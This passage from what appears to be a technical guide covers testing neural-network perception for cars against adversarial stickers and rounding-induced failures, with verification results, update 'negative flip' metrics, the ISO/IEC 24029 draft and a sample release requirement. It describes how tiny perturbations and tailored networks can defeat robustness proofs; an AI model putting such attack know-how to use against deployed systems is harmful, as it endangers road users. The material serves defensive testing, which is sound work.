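1. They darkened a test image until the program only just declared it robust.
2. They had the program find the image within the budget that came closest to changing the label.
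3. They changed its pixel values at random by at most 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network gave a wrong answer.

The test used 64 images and five implementations of the same convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics cards, all with the same weights. It produced a wrong answer in 82 of the 320 cases, and each wrong answer contradicted a proof. The fastest graphics card method, which also has the largest rounding errors, failed on 32 of the 64 images, and the most accurate one failed on 8.

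A sticker can't exploit these failures, because the changes are about 20,000 times smaller than one brightness step and the images lie at the very edge of the proven region. But a proof that assumes one kind of arithmetic may not hold for a product that uses another. The choice of convolution method, which an engineer may leave to the compiler, quadrupled the failures here. Jia and Rinard also reject the fix of proving robustness for a budget of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error stays within that margin.

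A dishonest supplier could go further and design a network to pass the proof program. Jia and Rinard built a network that a second, more cautious proof program certified as robust, then made the network fail in all five implementations. A customer who accepts an outside network because of a proof should therefore run the proof program on a network that the supplier could not tailor to it, or use a program that accounts for rounding.

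### Proofs on the network that runs in the car

Quantization makes exact proofs easier in one respect, because integers add up to the same total in any order if the chip reserves enough bits. Jia and Rinard suggest making all activations (the values that layers pass on) multiples of one step size and all weights multiples of another, so that every exact result is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. Rounding to the nearest multiple then removes the accumulated error, as long as that error stays below half the product.

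Giacobbe and colleagues proved robustness directly on the rounded network, including every rounding operation. The median time per image was 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and nearly 9 hours at 10 bits. At the 8-bit rate, 1,000 images would take about five months on one processor core. On a network of 2,238 neurons, thousands of times smaller than the detectors in cars, the method worked at 6 bits but timed out on every image at 7 bits and above.

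PatchCleanser's masking proof, which covers one small patch in a classifier's input image, needs only the network's predictions on 666 masked copies of each image. A tester can collect those predictions from the compiled program on the car's own chip, so the proof also covers the rounding, the compiler and the chip. At 5 milliseconds a run, testing 1,000 crops takes 56 minutes. The proof holds only if the chip always gives the same output for the same input and the car uses the masking defence while driving.

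### An update that is better on average

Suppose a supplier retrains a network and robust accuracy rises from 90 to 91 percent on 1,000 test images. The total can hide this:

| | Robust after the update | Vulnerable after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust before | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Vulnerable before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The update made 4 percent of the images (40) newly vulnerable and 5 percent (50) newly robust. This net improvement may be due to chance. If each of the 90 changed images were equally likely to go either way, a gap of ten or more between the two groups would appear about a third of the time. The 40 new failures could also all be of one kind. For example, if stop signs make up 4 percent of the test images, the update could have made every one of them vulnerable.

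Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these new failures robustness negative flips. For $m$ test images with correct labels $y_j$, their share is

$$\mathrm{RNF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x'_j) = y_j \;\wedge\; \hat{y}^{\text{new}}(x''_j) \ne y_j\big]$$

where $x'_j$ is the result of an attack on the old network and $x''_j$ the result of a separate attack on the new one. The second attack is needed for the same reason that a laboratory has to repeat its whole search after retraining.

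They compared seven published networks for CIFAR-10, all built to resist a perturbation budget of 8/255. Replacing a network with a more robust one made roughly 2 to 6 percent of the images newly vulnerable. In the closest match to the example above, the share of images that the attack could alter fell from 40.90 to 40.65 percent. Of the 2,000 images, 114 became robust and 109 became vulnerable, a net gain of 5. The seven networks differ in design and training, so retraining a single network on slightly more data may cause fewer changes. Some changes may also be due to chance, because the attack's search can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Running the search twice on an unchanged network would show how many.

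Angioni and colleagues also propose penalising the new network during training for departing from the old network's outputs on attacked images that the old one got right. Across ten updates, this lowered the share of newly vulnerable images by an average of only 0.18 percentage points, and the lowest share was still 2.8 percent. A contract that allows no new failures would therefore be unrealistic for this kind of test.

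An older method that preserves only ordinary accuracy did much worse. In one update, it reduced the error on unaltered images from 12.9 to 5.4 percent compared with simply switching to the new network, but robust accuracy fell from 59 to 16 percent. A supplier who tested only unaltered images would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of robustness.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks at deployment

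The December 2025 draft of Part 3 covers rounding and compilation in a short clause on deployment. Under this clause, statistical methods "should be used to assess the impact of a change of arithmetic" or of the technology stack, and to check that the network still meets its earlier thresholds. Where applicable, the assessment "shall take into account" the changed arithmetic of each operator and "the impact of the reordering of numerical expressions". The draft refers to subclause 7.4 of Part 2, "During deployment", for details.

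The clause identifies the right problems, but "should" only recommends the assessment, and "shall" applies only once someone has chosen to carry it out. Comparing results with thresholds is also too coarse for updates. If the threshold is 85 percent, a network that goes from 90 to 91 percent passes, regardless of what happened to the 40 images.

For a network that keeps learning in use, the draft requires tests on both the new and the previous data. This rule doesn't clearly cover a car maker that sends out a retrained network twice a year. The draft also requires re-evaluation to repeat the original verification, but only if re-evaluation is part of the system's life cycle. A supplier who plans no re-evaluation can avoid this, so the contract has to specify what triggers a repeat.

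### Which changes trigger which tests

Repeating everything after each change would be expensive. The sticker requirement derived from the stop sign experiments takes 200 working hours of searching and 36 hours of driving. With six updates a year, that adds up to about 1,400 hours for one kind of attack. A cheaper arrangement matches the test to the change:

| Change | Minimum repeat |
|---|---|
| Compiler, software library or chip, with the same weights | Compare outputs on recorded and attacked images; if any label changes, search for new attacks |
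| Number of bits, rounding steps, or the images used to choose them | New attack search on the compiled program, then the track |
| Weights, including small add-on modules | The same, plus a count of newly broken cases |
| Cut-off score or tracker settings | The track, with the worst known stickers |
| Camera, lens or image processing | Everything |

The table includes add-on modules because a supplier can change a network's behaviour without replacing the original weights. *Recti-Q* sends cars only a small set of extra parameters to restore the robustness lost in rounding. A version check that covers only the main weights file would miss such an update.

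At 30 images a second, the comparison in the first row takes under an hour for 100,000 recorded frames, and a wrong rounding step would show up at once. The set also needs attacked images, because agreement on ordinary frames is little evidence of agreement under attack. Searching for attacks is harder on the car's computer, because a chip built for integer arithmetic usually can't calculate gradients. Testers can search on a software copy that reproduces the rounding exactly, then replay the results on the chip.

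A limit on newly broken cases also needs a fixed baseline. If each update is allowed to break 3 percent of the cases that the previous release withstood, ten updates could break many cases that the first approved release withstood, even if average robustness never falls. The tester should therefore compare each release with both the previous release and the first approved one.

### The requirement that an update yields

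With invented figures, a requirement for each new release could be:

1. Function and operating conditions: the perception component, compiled for the production computer, reports a 75-centimetre stop sign without interruption from 40 to 10 metres before it. The car approaches at up to 50 km/h on a straight, dry road in daylight.
2. Attacker's means: the attacker puts one or two stickers of printed plain paper on the face of one sign, covering at most 624 square centimetres in total. He knows the weights, the rounding steps and the compiler settings, and designs the stickers for the compiled version.
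3. Measure: the share of sign images that withstood the attack search on an earlier release and fail on the new one, counted separately in three distance bands of 10 metres. On the track, the testers count approaches with an interruption for each sticker layout.
4. Threshold: at most 3 percent newly broken images in any band, compared with the previous release and with the first approved one, and at least 80 percent robust accuracy in each band. A release that truly breaks 5 percent would pass a single band less than 1 percent of the time. On the track, no interruption in 60 approaches with any layout or with the unaltered sign.
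5. Test procedure and effort: the testers use 1,000 images per band and attack exact software copies of all the releases with the same 100-step search from ten starts. They replay the 30,000 results for the new release on the production computer, which takes 17 minutes at 30 images a second. They then print the five worst new layouts and the five worst from the previous release. With the unaltered sign, that makes 660 approaches, or 22 hours at two minutes each. The table above decides which of these tests a smaller change requires.
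6. Exact system version tested: a digital fingerprint of the compiled program and every add-on module, with version numbers for the weights, the rounding steps, the compiler, its libraries, the chip, the camera and the tracker. The supplier keeps the first approved release in working order, since later comparisons depend on it.
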